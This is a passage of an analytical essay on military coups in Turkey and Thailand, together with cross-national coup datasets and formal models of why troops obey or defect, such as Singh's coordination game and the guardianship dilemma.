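Soldiers also occupied the state broadcaster, TRT, and forced a presenter to read a declaration from a "Peace at Home Council", a name that echoed one of Atatürk's slogans. Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım had already told television channels by phone before 11.30 p.m. that a rogue faction in the army was responsible, according to a Turkish Foreign Ministry timeline. At 12.24 a.m. Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk by video call and asked people to go into the streets.

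Thousands did, and they confronted the soldiers despite repeated attacks. Police retook TRT. Yıldırım authorised an air force general to shoot down the plotters' aircraft, and loyal forces struck the runway of Akıncı air base, where the plotters had taken Akar. Yıldırım declared the coup over at 12.57 p.m.

Esen and Gumuscu, in *Turkey* (2017), explain the coup's failure partly by the AKP's control of the media and access to public and private resources, which helped it mobilise supporters quickly. Elections had also given the government legitimacy, and opposition parties preferred it to an uncertain future under military rule. The Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on the plotters' position outside the chain of command, which left them with too few forces. The early start, the commanders' refusals and the crowds all took effect within a few hours, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

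The official toll is 253 dead and more than 2,700 injured, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye marks 10th anniversary of 2016 coup attempt* (2026). Other counts differ slightly.

### What remains in dispute

Turkish authorities say Gülen directed the coup from Pennsylvania. He denied it until his death in October 2024, and the United States never extradited him, despite seven requests. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s post-coup crackdown, 10 years on* (2026) argues that the planning and chain of command remain unresolved. The centre is close to Gülen's movement, but some of its points do not depend on trusting it. Parliament's commission of inquiry never published its final report, and neither Akar nor the intelligence chief, Hakan Fidan, testified to the commission or in court.

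Many soldiers told the courts that phone alerts about a terrorist attack had summoned them to their units and that they did not know they were joining a coup. Defendants had an obvious reason to claim this, but it is plausible for many of the privates and students, especially since terrorists had attacked Istanbul's airport less than three weeks earlier.

Some critics suspect that the government staged the coup. SETA, a pro-government research institute, replies that the scale of the mobilisation and the confusion among the plotters suggest a genuine attempt. SETA has the better argument on this point, because arranging to have its own parliament bombed would be an absurd risk for a government. Testimony from Akar and Fidan might have answered the harder question of what they knew that afternoon and why the warning did not stop the coup.

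Esen, who is not defending the government, also attributes the coup to a growing faction of religious officers. The case that Gülenists formed the core of the coup is therefore stronger than the case that Gülen personally ordered it, or that all the participants shared his followers' aims.

### Purges and a new command structure

By the next day the judicial board had suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors. Nobody could have investigated that many people overnight, so officials probably had lists ready. During a two-year state of emergency, the government dismissed over 121,000 civil servants and expelled more than 26,000 members of the armed forces, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom. The military expulsions were about three times the General Staff's count of participants.

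The same organisation estimates that police have detained about 390,000 people since the coup. Demokraatti's *Turkin oppositio on yhä ahtaammalla* (2026) notes that no independent figure exists. In July 2026 prosecutors ordered the detention of almost a thousand more suspected members of the movement.

A referendum in 2017 replaced parliamentary government with a strong presidency. The Supreme Military Council now consists of the president, the vice-president, six ministers and only four officers. Esen thinks Erdoğan has been trying to build a partisan army as protection against coups, much as Menderes did in the 1950s. Menderes secured the support of the top generals but lost that of the officers below them. The political scientist Tuba Eldem warns that the government has lost interest in defence reform while the army still has to restore its command hierarchy, cohesion and morale.

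### A brake on majorities or a source of weakness

Defenders of guardianship argue that it restrained elected governments when nothing else could. Middle East Forum, an American think tank sympathetic to this view, says that Turks distrusted politicians and generally supported military action. The best example is the 1960 coup. Menderes had a large majority and was using it against the opposition, and Turkey had no constitutional court to stop him. The constitution that followed the coup created one, along with a second chamber of parliament.

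The junta closed Menderes's party and hanged him, but a month later parties claiming to be successors to his party won a majority of seats. Demirel, whom the generals removed in 1971 and again in 1980, eventually became president. Closing parties and banning their leaders did not change how people voted, but it forced politicians to keep rebuilding their organisations. Parties also recruited retired officers to keep them informed about the army, which gave these unelected officers influence.

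After 1971 the generals used successive governments to cut back the civil liberties in the 1961 constitution, which an earlier junta had sponsored. The legal researcher Mert Akgün says in Daily Sabah's *Türkiye’s National Security Council moves beyond its troubled past* that the constitutions written after coups made the National Security Council a tool for overseeing governments. Akgün works for the think tank SETA, but the council's powers under the 1982 constitution support his claim.

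The Turkish military's record as a guardian is worse than its defenders admit. Their claim that it restrained an abusive majority rests mostly on the 1960 coup, while the generals themselves, or governments they had installed, carried out the repression that followed the interventions of 1971 and 1980.

The end of guardianship has not brought stronger civilian checks, however. Istanbul's opposition mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, has been in prison since March 2025. The authorities have detained, removed or replaced more than 40 elected mayors and local leaders since the 2024 local elections, according to a BBC count cited by Demokraatti. The accused mayors deny the charges, which include bribery, and call the cases political. Defenders of the army's old role can blame this on its absence from politics. Critics can answer that courts and parties stayed weak because generals kept taking over their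 work or overturning it. Turkey's history alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

### The lieutenants' oath

On 30 August 2024, after President Erdoğan had left the army academy's graduation ceremony, nearly 500 new lieutenants recited an officers' oath, crossed their swords and chanted that they were Mustafa Kemal's soldiers. The academy had used the oath from 1995 until it was removed from the regulations in 2023. A week later, Erdoğan asked whom the swords were meant for.

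In January 2025 a disciplinary board voted five to four to expel five of the lieutenants, including Ebru Eroğlu, who had graduated first in her class. The board's chairman, a lieutenant general, was among the four dissenters. Sözcü's *Teğmenler davasında mahkemeler ayrı kararlar kelimesi kelimesine aynı* quotes their opinion that neither the slogan nor the oath was unlawful. It also mentions press reports that the board had first voted seven to two against expulsion.

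The defence ministry said it was punishing indiscipline, regardless of what the oath said. Takvim's *Yargı korsan yeminin faturasını kesti* (2026), a pro-government account, stresses that the lieutenants had ignored their superiors' warnings and arranged the recital by message. They told investigators they thought the oath would have more effect in front of the press. An army can reasonably punish officers for defying an order at a public ceremony, but ending their careers suggests that the government also saw the Kemalist slogan as a political challenge. The split on the board shows that senior officers disagreed about that, though reciting an oath is far less serious than planning a coup.

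Samanyolu Haber's *Mahkemeden ‘kılıçlı yemin’ kararları* (2026) reports that one of the five, Deniz Demirtaş, won his case and returned to duty, but a higher court removed him again after the ministry appealed. Courts rejected the other four cases, the last in June 2026.

The board had also expelled three of the lieutenants' commanders for failing to prevent the recital, and courts have ruled in favor of all three, according to *Kılıçlı yemin sonrası ihraç edilen tabur komutanı için göreve iade kararı*. The battalion commander had refused the lieutenants' request to recite the oath and ordered them not to. The Ankara court held that he deserved at most a cut in pay for not doing more to stop them.

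## The historical record in Thailand from 1932 to the present

Thai officers who seize power usually say that they are protecting the monarchy. Unlike Turkish generals, who could interpret Kemalism for themselves because Atatürk was dead, they have had to deal with a living king who could endorse or disown them. In 1981 and 1992, the palace publicly intervened against the officer who had the most troops in Bangkok, and both times that officer lost.

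### Counting the coups

*On the Coexistence of Democracy and Monarchy* puts Thailand's total at 13 coups and 20 constitutions. The coup figure fits a list of successful seizures of power that excludes the revolution of June 1932: two in 1933, then one each in 1947, 1948, 1951, 1957, 1958, 1971, 1976, 1977, 1991, 2006 and 2014. Those of April 1933 and 1971 were self-coups, in which sitting prime ministers shut down their own parliaments.

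Failed attempts are harder to count. Rebel troops rose and were defeated in October 1933, 1949, June 1951, March 1977, April 1981 and September 1985, and the list is longer if it includes plots that the authorities stopped in advance. TIME's *Thailand* called the revolt of April 1981 the 14th coup since 1932. Only ten of the 13 successful coups had happened by then, so the magazine must have counted some failures.

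### How the crown returned

In June 1932 a group of officers and civilians called the People's Party ended the absolute monarchy. They kept a king with less power, partly because he could lend the revolution some legitimacy, according to *The Military and Democratic Backsliding in Thailand* (Panduprasert, 2019). For the next 25 years, military factions fought each other for power, and the palace had little say in who won.

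The navy revolt of June 1951 was the bloodiest of these contests. Naval officers kidnapped the prime minister, Field Marshal Phibun, and held him on the fleet's flagship in the middle of Bangkok. Khaosod English's *Battlefield Bangkok* (2018) describes air force bombers attacking the ship while army troops fired on it from the riverbank. Phibun was still on board and had to swim ashore. King Bhumibol, then 23, was living in Europe.

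Field Marshal Sarit Thanarat, who took power in 1957, revived the older idea that soldiers serve the monarch directly. D+C, a German development magazine, connects this to his campaign against communism. The United States also supported the monarchy's revival to counter communism. By the 1970s King Bhumibol had enough prestige to intervene in a crisis himself, as he did in October 1973, when a student-led uprising forced the military rulers out.

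The jurist Bowornsak Uwanno, who helped draft several constitutions, later argued that such interventions had made the monarchy the "Supreme Arbitrator and Conciliator of the Nation". Constant wanted a king to play much the same role, but with his powers listed in a constitution, whereas Thailand's crisis monarchy rested on custom. Bowornsak cited 1973, 1992 and 2006 as examples but left out October 1976, when a massacre of student protesters in Bangkok ended in another coup and the crown did not protect the elected government.

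### April 1981

On 1 April 1981 General Sant Chitpatima, the deputy army commander, seized Bangkok with a group of mid-ranking officers known as the Young Turks. He had 42 battalions, according to Thairath, a Thai newspaper. The prime minister, General Prem Tinsulanonda, escaped to the Second Army's headquarters in Nakhon Ratchasima, in the north-east. The royal family joined him there, according to the Bangkok Post's *Prem has last laugh as ‘April Fool’s Coup’ is quashed*.

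The rebels still held the capital, but Prem could now present them as disloyal to the crown. Government leaflets accused them of driving the royal family out of Bangkok. In a message, Queen Sirikit expressed trust in Prem and asked the army's factions to unite. On 3 April General Chavalit Yongchaiyudh flew into Don Mueang airport with six battalions, and the much larger rebel force surrendered without a fight. Chavalit said the Young Turks had lost morale and begun to act like defenders.

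This is the best evidence that palace support could matter more than troop numbers, but Prem had other advantages. He was army commander as well as prime minister, so an officer who stayed with him was obeying both his civilian and his military superior. Prem was also at a regional army's headquarters and could probably have called on more than Chavalit's six battalions.

The result did not look certain at the time either. The Christian Science Monitor's *Indecisive Thai coup hurts royal prestige; war possible*, written while the two sides were reportedly negotiating, described Sant as apparently still in control. Prem claimed royal support and said the king and queen were under his protection. If the royal family had stayed in Bangkok, Sant might have made that claim instead.

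By comparison, the failure of the March 1977 coup can be explained by the small size of the rebel force, without reference to the palace. General Chalard Hiranyasiri had only about 300 soldiers, according to Bangkok Post's *Leader of abortive military putsch, Gen Chalard, executed*. Loyal commanders announced on television that the government had not fallen, surrounded him with tanks and accepted his men's surrender the same day.

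### May 1992

General Suchinda Kraprayoon, one of the leaders of the 1991 coup, became prime minister in April 1992 without standing for election. Chamlong Srimuang, a retired general and former governor of Bangkok, led the huge protests that followed. Soldiers killed at least 52 people between 17 and 20 May, according to the University of Leeds' *Lessons of the 23 February 1991 coup*.

On the night of 20 May the king summoned Suchinda and Chamlong and rebuked them. Chamlong told the protesters to go home, and Suchinda resigned four days later, after 48 days in office.

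The king ended the shooting by changing Suchinda's decision, though people often remember him as stopping the army itself. Suchinda was the lawful prime minister, so the soldiers faced no dispute over who was in command. They had followed orders to shoot for three days, and they continued to obey the chain of command after the king intervened. His intervention probably prevented more deaths, but it came after at least 52 people had died. Soldiers could have refused to fire on the first day.

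### Three theories of the palace and the army

*Network Monarchy* summarises the British political scientist Duncan McCargo's 2005 explanation of how the palace had influence even when the king did nothing in public. McCargo argued that Bhumibol typically worked through proxies. After 1992 the most important of them were Prem and other members of the Privy Council, the king's advisory body.

In an interview published as Nordic Asia Podcast's *Transcript*, McCargo illustrates "network monarchy" with a cup of coffee. When he taught in Leeds, he had to fetch his own, but his students in Shanghai noticed that he wanted one and brought it without being asked. Courtiers, generals and judges can serve a king in the same way, so an intervention may have no royal order behind it for historians to find. This makes the idea realistic but hard to test, because almost anything a royalist does can count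 as evidence for it. Critics also complain that McCargo never settled who belongs to the network.

In a 2016 article, Paul Chambers and Napisa Waitoolkiat instead described a "monarchised military". Supalak Ganjanakhundee's chapter *The Monarchized Military* (2023) quotes their description of "an asymmetrical nexus" between the monarch and his Privy Council on one side and the military leadership on the other. The army protects the crown and gains legitimacy from it, but the crown is the senior partner. At a panel reported by Prachatai, a Thai news site, Supalak compared the crown to a master and the army to a servant.

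McCargo agrees that the two institutions have grown closer since 2006 but insists that they are separate. He points out that between 1992 and 2006 the palace worked mainly with lawyers, doctors, academics and other civilians who wanted political reform.

The French legal scholar Eugénie Mérieau moved the focus to judges. Her *Thailand's Deep State, Royal Power and the Constitutional Court (1997–2015)* (2016) describes a "deep state" of unelected officials who keep control behind normally working democratic institutions. In the Kyoto Review of Southeast Asia the same year, she argued that elites expected trouble after Bhumibol's death and so tried, "more or less consciously", to transfer the king's crisis powers to the Constitutional Court. An early draft of the 1997 constitution would have let the Court decide what custom required when the text did not cover a case. A 2007 proposal would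 have let the heads of the three highest courts choose a caretaker cabinet. Drafters dropped both provisions, but in 2016 they again gave the Court the power to interpret constitutional custom.

McCargo rejects this theory and says that one must choose between it and his own. The judges he studied were often nervous and confused, partly because the palace sent mixed messages and at times seemed sympathetic to a government that the deep state supposedly opposed. Mérieau's drafting history shows that influential people kept trying to make the Court an arbiter, but it is weaker evidence that soldiers, judges and courtiers were following a common plan.

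Chambers and Napisa's theory is the most useful for explaining whom troops obey, because it shows why officers would abandon a general with 42 battalions. McCargo's better explains how an officer might act for the palace without instructions. Mérieau's explains little about soldiers, since a judge cannot order a battalion to move, but it explains a good deal about why soldiers have had less to do since 2014.

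### The coup of September 2006

Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications tycoon, won elections by a landslide in 2001 and 2005. He also placed allies in the army and police, so by 2006 some officers owed their careers to him and others were closer to Prem. A royalist movement, the People's Alliance for Democracy, protested against him for months, and the opposition boycotted the April 2006 election.

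The protesters asked the king to appoint a different prime minister under Article 7 of the constitution, which required officials to follow custom where the text had no rule. Bhumibol refused on 25 April, saying that the article gave him no such power, and asked the courts to deal with the crisis. The Constitutional Court soon declared the election unconstitutional.

On 19 September the army took over while Thaksin was at the United Nations in New York. No unit fought for him, although he was the lawful head of government and had friends in command. His absence was surely part of the reason. Officers could also guess which side the palace preferred, and what followed supported their guess. The king endorsed the coup leader the next day, and the new prime minister, Surayud Chulanont, came from the Privy Council.

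World Politics Review's *Courting Disaster* notes that critics accused the palace of backing the coup. The public record does not establish that the king approved it in advance. He endorsed it after the army already held Bangkok, so his endorsement cannot have prompted the first units to move, though it may well explain why nobody tried to reverse the coup.

### The talks of May 2014

Thaksin's sister Yingluck became prime minister after the 2011 election. From late 2013 a conservative movement, the People's Democratic Reform Committee, occupied roads and government offices in Bangkok. It demanded her removal and, according to Sopranzetti's *Thailand's Relapse*, deep constitutional reforms before any new election. Yingluck called an election anyway. The Constitutional Court annulled it and removed her from office in May 2014.

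Kasian Tejapira (2016) argues that such movements tried to make the country ungovernable so that the king would have to intervene. The king did not intervene this time. General Prayuth Chan-ocha, the army chief, imposed martial law on 20 May, saying he wanted to restore peace, and summoned the rival parties to talks. When the caretaker government refused to resign, he announced on 22 May that he was taking power, and soldiers detained the people he had been negotiating with.

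The army had some grounds for acting. The protests had lasted seven months and brought much of the government to a standstill, and Kasian sees the coup partly as an attempt to hold the state together. But Prayuth was a poor mediator because he would take power himself if the talks failed. The protesters also had little reason to compromise, since a coup would remove the government and bring reform before elections. They got both, under a junta that ruled for five years.

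In 2014, as in 2006, the army's own commander led the coup, so the troops had no real choice of commander and an ordinary officer could join by obeying his superior. Yingluck's remaining ministers were civilians with no general supporting them, whereas Prem had been an army chief with the royal family at his side.

### The appointed Senate

After 2014 the junta tried to get the results of a coup without staging another one. Apipol Sae-Tung argues that it relied on law because it lacked legitimacy and a regime cannot survive on repression alone. Its main tool was a temporary clause in the 2017 constitution, which for five years let 250 senators picked by the junta vote with the 500 elected members of the House on who became prime minister. A candidate needed 376 of the 750 votes, so one with the whole Senate's support needed only 126 elected members.

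New Mandala's *Thailand's network military*, written in 2016 under a pen name, predicted that these formal controls would let the army rely less on the monarchy. The prediction was half right. Prayuth remained prime minister after the 2019 election with the Senate's help. In 2023 the progressive Move Forward party finished first after promising to change the royal defamation law and reduce the army's power. The senators kept it out of government without the army having to deploy troops.

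However, the monarchy remained just as important under the new king, Vajiralongkorn. *New King, Deep State* (The Diplomat, 2017) reports that he had the 2017 constitution revised before he promulgated it. In 2019 he transferred two Bangkok infantry regiments from the army's command to the palace's, so his authority as a referee no longer depends only on the army choosing to respect it. McCargo says that Vajiralongkorn gives open instructions, whereas his father relied on people to anticipate his wishes.

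The senators' power to vote for a prime minister expired in 2024. When Anutin Charnvirakul won a second term in March 2026, the House alone chose him, according to the royal command printed in *Anutin formally appointed Thailand’s PM for second term* (The Nation, Bangkok, 2026).

### Courts and election bodies

The Constitutional Court had already shown it could remove a government. According to Mérieau's *The Thai Constitutional Court, a Major Threat to Thai Democracy*, the junta left the Court in place and extended most of the judges' terms. In early 2019 a party allied with Thaksin nominated the king's elder sister for prime minister. The palace objected publicly, the Election Commission asked the Court to dissolve the party, and the Court did so before the election.

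By mid-2024, cases before the Constitutional Court threatened both Move Forward and Prime Minister Srettha Thavisin, NZCity reported. In August the judges dissolved Move Forward and, a week later, removed Srettha over a cabinet appointment.

These decisions make it less likely that soldiers will have to choose whom to obey, because a politician whom the judges have disqualified seldom reaches an office with the authority to give them orders. They don't settle whom the soldiers would obey if they did have to choose. The arrangement therefore still depends on the army, whose generals would probably side with the Court against an elected government that defied it.

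### Cambodia and the Anutin government

The next prime minister, Thaksin's daughter Paetongtarn Shinawatra, lost office over the border dispute with Cambodia. In June 2025 someone leaked a telephone call in which she criticised a Thai regional commander to Hun Sen, Cambodia's former leader. The Constitutional Court removed her that August. Thai and Cambodian forces had two rounds of deadly fighting in 2025, and a fragile ceasefire was in place by March 2026.

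Anutin, who leads the conservative Bhumjaithai party, replaced her in September. The People's Party, Move Forward's successor, voted for him in return for a promise of an early election. In December he dissolved parliament before the People's Party could bring a no-confidence motion, as taz's *Thailand hat neuen Premierminister* reports. His party campaigned on national security and came first in the election on 8 February 2026. No conservative party had won an election in decades, according to The Straits Times' *Thai PM Anutin seals new coalition after February election*. Anutin then formed a coalition with Pheu Thai, Thaksin's party.

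Soon after first taking office, Anutin authorised the armed forces to take any measures they thought appropriate at the border without first consulting the government, AFP reports in Boursorama's *Thaïlande*. This may have made military sense during the fighting, but it also let commanders decide alone how far to escalate a conflict with a neighbouring state. In Prachatai's *Civil military relations*, Chambers expects the army to become more autonomous under Anutin. Chambers, a critic of the system, left Thailand after the authorities charged him with royal defamation in April 2025.

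In 2024, Pheu Thai politicians proposed a law that would have let the prime minister suspend officers suspected of plotting a coup, but its sponsor withdrew it that December after coalition partners, including Anutin's party, objected. Because leaders of successful coups have received amnesties, this power might have been more useful than another criminal penalty. A prime minister could have used it before the troops moved, provided that the suspended general's subordinates accepted the suspension.

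In *The Anatomy of the Bhumjaithai System*, Lohatepanont (2026) calls Anutin's government one of the most dominant elected administrations of the past twenty years. Anutin and 17 ministers were due to face a no-confidence debate from 7 to 10 December 2026, according to The Star's *Thai PM Anutin and 17 ministers face no-confidence debate from Dec 7* (2026).

### Whether the army was a neutral referee

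In 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *General Prem's failure to halt political infighting prompts Thai coup* described an army that saw itself as a safeguard against ineffectual government. The record since 2006 does not fit that description, because Thaksin's government was unusually strong and the army and the Court have repeatedly removed prime ministers from the same political camp.

| Prime minister removed | Removed by | Who governed next |
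|---|---|---|
| Thaksin, 2006 | The army | Surayud, a privy councillor |
| Samak Sundaravej, 2008 | The Constitutional Court | Somchai Wongsawat, from the same party |
| Somchai, 2008 | The Constitutional Court | Abhisit Vejjajiva, from the opposition |
| Yingluck, 2014 | The Constitutional Court, and then the army removed her cabinet | Prayuth |
| Srettha, 2024 | The Constitutional Court | Paetongtarn, from the same party |
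| Paetongtarn, 2025 | The Constitutional Court | Anutin |

All six came from Thaksin's parties. Panduprasert adds that the army played a key part in assembling Abhisit's majority in 2008, which a neutral arbiter would not do.

The army's treatment of protesters is even harder to defend as neutral. In 2008 the government declared an emergency in Bangkok, but the army chief declined to use force against the royalist protesters occupying government offices. In 2010, under Abhisit, the army cleared Thaksin's supporters from the city centre, and nearly 100 people died in that spring's violence. There were armed men among the 2010 protesters, which explains part of the difference but not all of it.

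Thaksin tried to dominate the bodies that should have checked him, so defenders of the coups can fairly call him a danger to democracy. That could justify removing him, but it does not explain why the army kept working against parties that voters chose again in 2007 and 2011. The army has also gained from its coups. D+C reports that it raised its own budget after each one.

Hostility to Thaksin is only part of the explanation, because his party now sits in a government friendly to the army and the monarchy. The main target is now the People's Party, which came second in the February 2026 election. Ten of its new MPs, including its leader, face an ethics case for trying to reform the royal defamation law and could be banned from politics. Thai generals seem to tolerate almost any party that leaves the crown and the army's position alone.

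## Cross-national data and formal models of whom troops obey

The histories of Brazil, Turkey and Thailand show how particular commanders chose whom to obey, but three countries are too few to show how often coups succeed or what makes success more likely. Political scientists have therefore compiled lists of coups worldwide. They have also built formal models, which reduce a commander's choice to a few quantities so that anyone can check the conclusions.

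### Counting coup attempts

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts in those years, of which 227 succeeded. They define a coup attempt as an open and illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the sitting executive. It succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 Soviet plot that deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days counts as a failure.

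To build the list, they merged 14 earlier ones and checked the doubtful entries against press reports. They dropped 167 entries because nobody had openly tried to take power. Most of these were plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. They dropped another 52 because the chief executive was seizing power, so their data exclude self-coups. They also leave out lawful pressure, such as when the Thai army chief bluntly advised Prime Minister Somchai in 2008 to step down.

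Coup success rates varied little between most regions, from 46 per cent in the Middle East to 56 per cent in Asia. Europe's rate was lower, but there were only 12 attempts there. Attempts became rarer after peaking in the mid-1960s, although 12 of the 18 between 2003 and 2010 succeeded.

Later totals are approximate. Sayed (2025), in *The Military Junta Obsession*, gives 492 coup attempts worldwide since the 1950s, 220 of them in Africa. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports 245 successful coups in Powell and Thyne's data for 1950–2024, which would keep the long-run success rate near one half. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced larger updates that would substantially revise the data.

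The Cline Center's broader *Coup d'État Project* covers 1945 to early 2026 and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them, so the rate depends heavily on how far a plan must go before researchers count it.

Even a carefully measured success rate for coups is easy to misread. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) argues that it reflects the plotters' own calculation of risk more than the weakness of the governments they attack. Suppose a plotter gains V if the coup succeeds and loses L if it fails, compared with doing nothing. He should act once his chance of success reaches L/(V + L), which is one half if he has as much to lose as to gain. In that case, plotters who act as soon as they reach the threshold will succeed about half the time, whether their country offers such an opportunity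 every year or once a century.

Capozza's argument is theoretical, and plotters often misjudge their chances. But the argument is a good reason not to conclude from the data that a general who ordered his troops against a randomly chosen government would have an even chance of winning.

### Rank and the odds of success

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied why some coup attempts succeed and others fail. He used a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants, according to the bookseller Speedyhen's description. His total is larger than Powell and Thyne's although it covers ten fewer years, which shows how much their definitions of a coup attempt differ.

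Singh found that coups are more likely to succeed when their leaders hold higher rank. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, Orbach (2017) explains that generals can use their connections and influence to control information and convince other officers that the outcome is already settled. Coups led by middle- or low-ranking officers are harder to carry out and more likely to turn bloody.

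The Turkish record fits this pattern, since the high command succeeded in 1971, 1980 and 1997, while most revolts by lower ranks failed. But rank may not cause all of the difference. A general can take his time sounding out colleagues and quietly give up if they object, so the attempts generals make may be those with the most support. A captain who fears arrest may have to act before he knows who supports him.

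### Each commander watches the others

Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person has an incentive to do what the others are doing, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and to be on the winning side. Singh rejects two common views of a coup, as a battle that the stronger side should win and as an election among officers that the more popular side should win.

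In an example of this game, President Adler has voided the election she lost to Brandt, and the colonel must choose which of them to obey. A brigadier who commands the tanks an hour away faces the same choice. Both officers think Brandt won and would prefer to serve her. The invented numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to each officer, with the colonel's payoff first.

| | Brigadier backs Brandt | Brigadier backs Adler |
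|---|---|---|
| **Colonel backs Brandt** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Colonel backs Adler** | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

If both back Brandt, neither has a reason to switch. But the same is true if both back Adler, because an officer who switched alone would get 0 instead of 8. So they can keep in power a president whom neither wants.

The colonel's choice depends on p, the probability he assigns to the brigadier backing Brandt. Backing Brandt is worth 10p to him on average and backing Adler is worth 8(1 − p), so he should back Brandt only if p is above 8/18, or about 0.44. His preference for Brandt affects his choice only by lowering this threshold from one half.

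A stronger preference would matter more. If serving Adler were worth only 2 to each officer, the colonel would back Brandt at any estimate above 0.17. But fear of a split reduces the effect of preferences, because the more the colonel dreads a civil war, the more his decision depends on what he expects the brigadier to do. If the two officers would fight each other, and each values that outcome at −20 instead of 0, the threshold in the original game rises to 0.48.

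Real commanders watch dozens of units instead of one, and they can wait before taking a side, as several did in Brazil in 1964. The first few declarations can therefore matter more than the number of troops behind them.

### What a broadcast or a captured building changes

Suppose the colonel starts with an estimate of 0.5, so he intends to back Brandt. One of Adler's generals then appears on television and announces that every garrison has declared for her. The colonel suspects this is a lie, but he knows the brigadier is also watching and may believe it, or may disbelieve it but worry that the colonel believes it. If the colonel's estimate falls to 0.4, he will back Adler, and the brigadier has the same reason to do so. If both do, the general's false claim comes true, even though neither officer has changed his mind about who won the election.

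A public broadcast works better than telephoning each officer because everyone knows that the others received the same message. Singh therefore thinks plotters should use their airtime to claim that they have already won, instead of explaining why their cause is just. According to Australian Outlook, he calls this "making a fact", which means bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides.

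A captured building is harder to fake than a claim of support. If Adler's troops hold the television station, at least one unit has obeyed her and nobody has yet driven it out. Even if the station has no military value, its capture can help other commanders judge what their colleagues are doing.

By Singh's account, the plotters in Moscow in 1991 had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side. Yeltsin's supporters spread the idea that troops were abandoning the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment.

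### How far beliefs outweigh convictions

Singh concludes that ideology does not matter during a coup. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose, and that they had considered their own interests and their responsibility for their soldiers. Their testimony is useful but somewhat self-serving, since an officer who helped a discredited regime would rather say he was protecting his men than say he agreed with it.

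Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that starting in 1950 leaves out important earlier coups. In the July 1944 plot against Hitler, the conspirators influenced many officers by assuring them that the army had joined the plot, while Hitler's fate was still uncertain. When the radio announced that he had survived, even supporters began to desert. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers and more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, with the sympathy of some senior generals. The revolt lost its support among the generals when Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put it down.

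Both cases count against the claim that ideology is irrelevant, but they fit the coordination game well. A German officer who privately despised Hitler still had to consider how many other soldiers revered him. Ideology can therefore decide a coup by changing what officers expect each other to do, even if some of them do not share it. This also helps explain why the Thai royal family's presence with the prime minister in 1981 weakened a much larger rebel force.

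Orbach's other criticism is that plotters can no longer monopolise information. In Turkey in 2016 they captured a television station, but the president could still address the country by telephone. Aslan (2020), in *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed*, finds that Turkey's successful coup of 1960 and failed coups of 1962, 1963 and 2016 strongly support the coordination approach. The two judgements are compatible because officers with many sources of news still need to know what other officers will do, even though control of one station matters less.

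### Rival security forces

Rulers can try to change this game by counterbalancing, which means building presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's command. De Bruin (2018) studied this strategy in *Preventing Coups d'état*, using data on state security forces and 16 case studies. Her later book draws on data from 110 countries over fifty years, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

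De Bruin found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with separate forces, mainly because some soldiers then have an incentive to resist. She found less support for the explanation that separate forces have trouble coordinating. A guard commander who expects the army to disband his unit after a coup, for example, gains little by joining the winners. In the payoff table, his reward for joining them might be 1 instead of 8, so he would resist even if he thought resistance would probably fail.

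But counterbalancing is not associated with fewer coup attempts, according to Hamilton College, where De Bruin teaches. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she says that regular officers may resent the rival forces enough to start a coup, and that the fighting is more likely to become a civil war. In Sudan, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces began such a war in April 2023 with an attack that Sayed says counts as a coup attempt.

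Researchers disagree about whether such measures also discourage attempts. In a 2012 study, Powell found that rival forces and other institutional safeguards lowered both the risk of coups and their chances of success. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, who had done his own research, was unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He wanted to see whether De Bruin's results on coup success would hold with other measures of counterbalancing. Causation is also hard to establish, because rulers who fear a coup have the most reason to create a second force.

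### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs an army strong enough to defeat her enemies, but such an army may also be able to remove her. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. "Guardians" here means any armed forces that protect a ruler, whether or not they claim to protect a founding doctrine, as Turkey's did.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a general who takes power also inherits the country's enemies, so a serious outside threat makes the ruler's job less attractive to him. They say the usual version of the dilemma leaves this out.

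Their model has one ruler and one general. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. The army's strength, S, is its resources multiplied by the general's competence, and the outside threat has a strength of T. A coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1), and the army defeats the threat with probability S/(S + T). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, the existing order gives him a smaller benefit b, and attempting a coup costs him c. His expected payoffs are

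- from loyalty, b × S/(S + T);
- from a coup, S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c.

McMahon and Slantchev's graphs use b = 0.25 and c = 0.30. With an army four times as strong as the ruler's guards, those values give the following results:

| Outside threat T | Chance of defeating it | Payoff from loyalty | Payoff from a coup | The general's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty |

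The same army is dangerous to the ruler when the threat is small and loyal when the threat is large. Solving for the army's strength gives the strongest army she can safely have, which is about 2.2 when the threat T is 1 and about 4.5 when T is 4. If she knows how serious the threat is, she can keep the army below this limit and avoid a coup, although the army may then be too weak to defeat the enemy.

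The dilemma returns when only the general knows the size of the threat. If the ruler thinks it is probably small, she keeps the army weak, and a large threat may destroy them both. If she thinks it is probably large, she builds a stronger army, which will turn on her if the threat proves small. McMahon and Slantchev therefore attribute coups to uncertainty about the threat rather than to the threat itself.

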